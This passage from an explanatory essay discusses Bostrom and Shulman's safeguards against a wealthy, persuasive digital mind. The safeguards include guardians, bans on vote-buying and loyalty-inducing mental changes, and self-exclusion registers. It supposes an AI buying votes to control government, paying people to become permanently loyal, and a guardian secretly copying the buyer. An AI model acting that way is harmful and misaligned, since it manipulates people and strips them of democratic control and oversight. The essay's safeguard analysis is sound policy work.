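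One objection is that these limits interfere with free speech. Bostrom and Shulman compare the limits to campaign finance laws, which restrict what billionaires and corporations can do to influence elections. The comparison seems fair for a mind with $10 trillion and extraordinary powers of persuasion, though Ana might say that she is an adult and can listen to whoever she likes. Letting her choose her own guardian would partly address her complaint.

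Ana would then have to trust the guardian. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that humans could find it hard to verify that an AI is honest, even when it is. They suggest that people could rely on experts they trust to check it, and be more confident if several independently checked AIs agree. If the guardian were secretly a copy of the buyer, Ana would be worse off than with no guardian, because she would be less careful.

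### Things nobody should be able to buy

The strictest remedy is to forbid some purchases at any price, and votes are the easiest case. The mind could buy 10 million votes at $1,000 each for $10 billion, a thousandth of its fortune. Any one voter might sensibly sell, because a single vote almost never decides an election, but together the sellers could give the mind control of the government. As with the town of a hundred households, the fact that everyone consented doesn't excuse the result. A ban on vote-buying protects people from what their neighbours might sell, so it isn't mainly paternalistic.

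A secret ballot makes votes hard to sell, because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. But a digital mind that could make Ana permanently loyal wouldn't need to check. So a ban on buying votes would do little unless it also covered buying that kind of loyalty. Bostrom and Shulman are particularly worried about pressure on people to adopt extreme loyalty to factions, and they list restrictions on certain kinds of mental modification as a possible safeguard.

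A ban on irreversible changes that affect only the seller is harder to justify. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the seller gives up the freedom that is our reason for respecting their choices. A change that removes Ana's ability to reconsider is quite similar. But people make permanent choices that few people would ban, such as having children, and Ana might want the $10 million to save her brother's life.

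A narrow ban seems best. It could forbid paying for changes that make someone loyal to the buyer or unwilling to reconsider the change, while still letting the digital mind pay Ana to lose her craving for cigarettes. The ban could also be temporary, since people might later learn which changes are safe. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. There is no similar case for banning the sale of a small plot of land, and a board that reviews risks can already stop the worst trials.

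People who dislike bans could still let Ana impose one on herself, much as gamblers can ask casinos to turn them away. She might join a public register of people whom nobody may pay to change what they want. If she signed it while she was calm, the mind would gain nothing by approaching her later in a weak moment, and nobody else would lose an option. She would have to wait several months before leaving the register, because otherwise the mind could pay her to take her name off.
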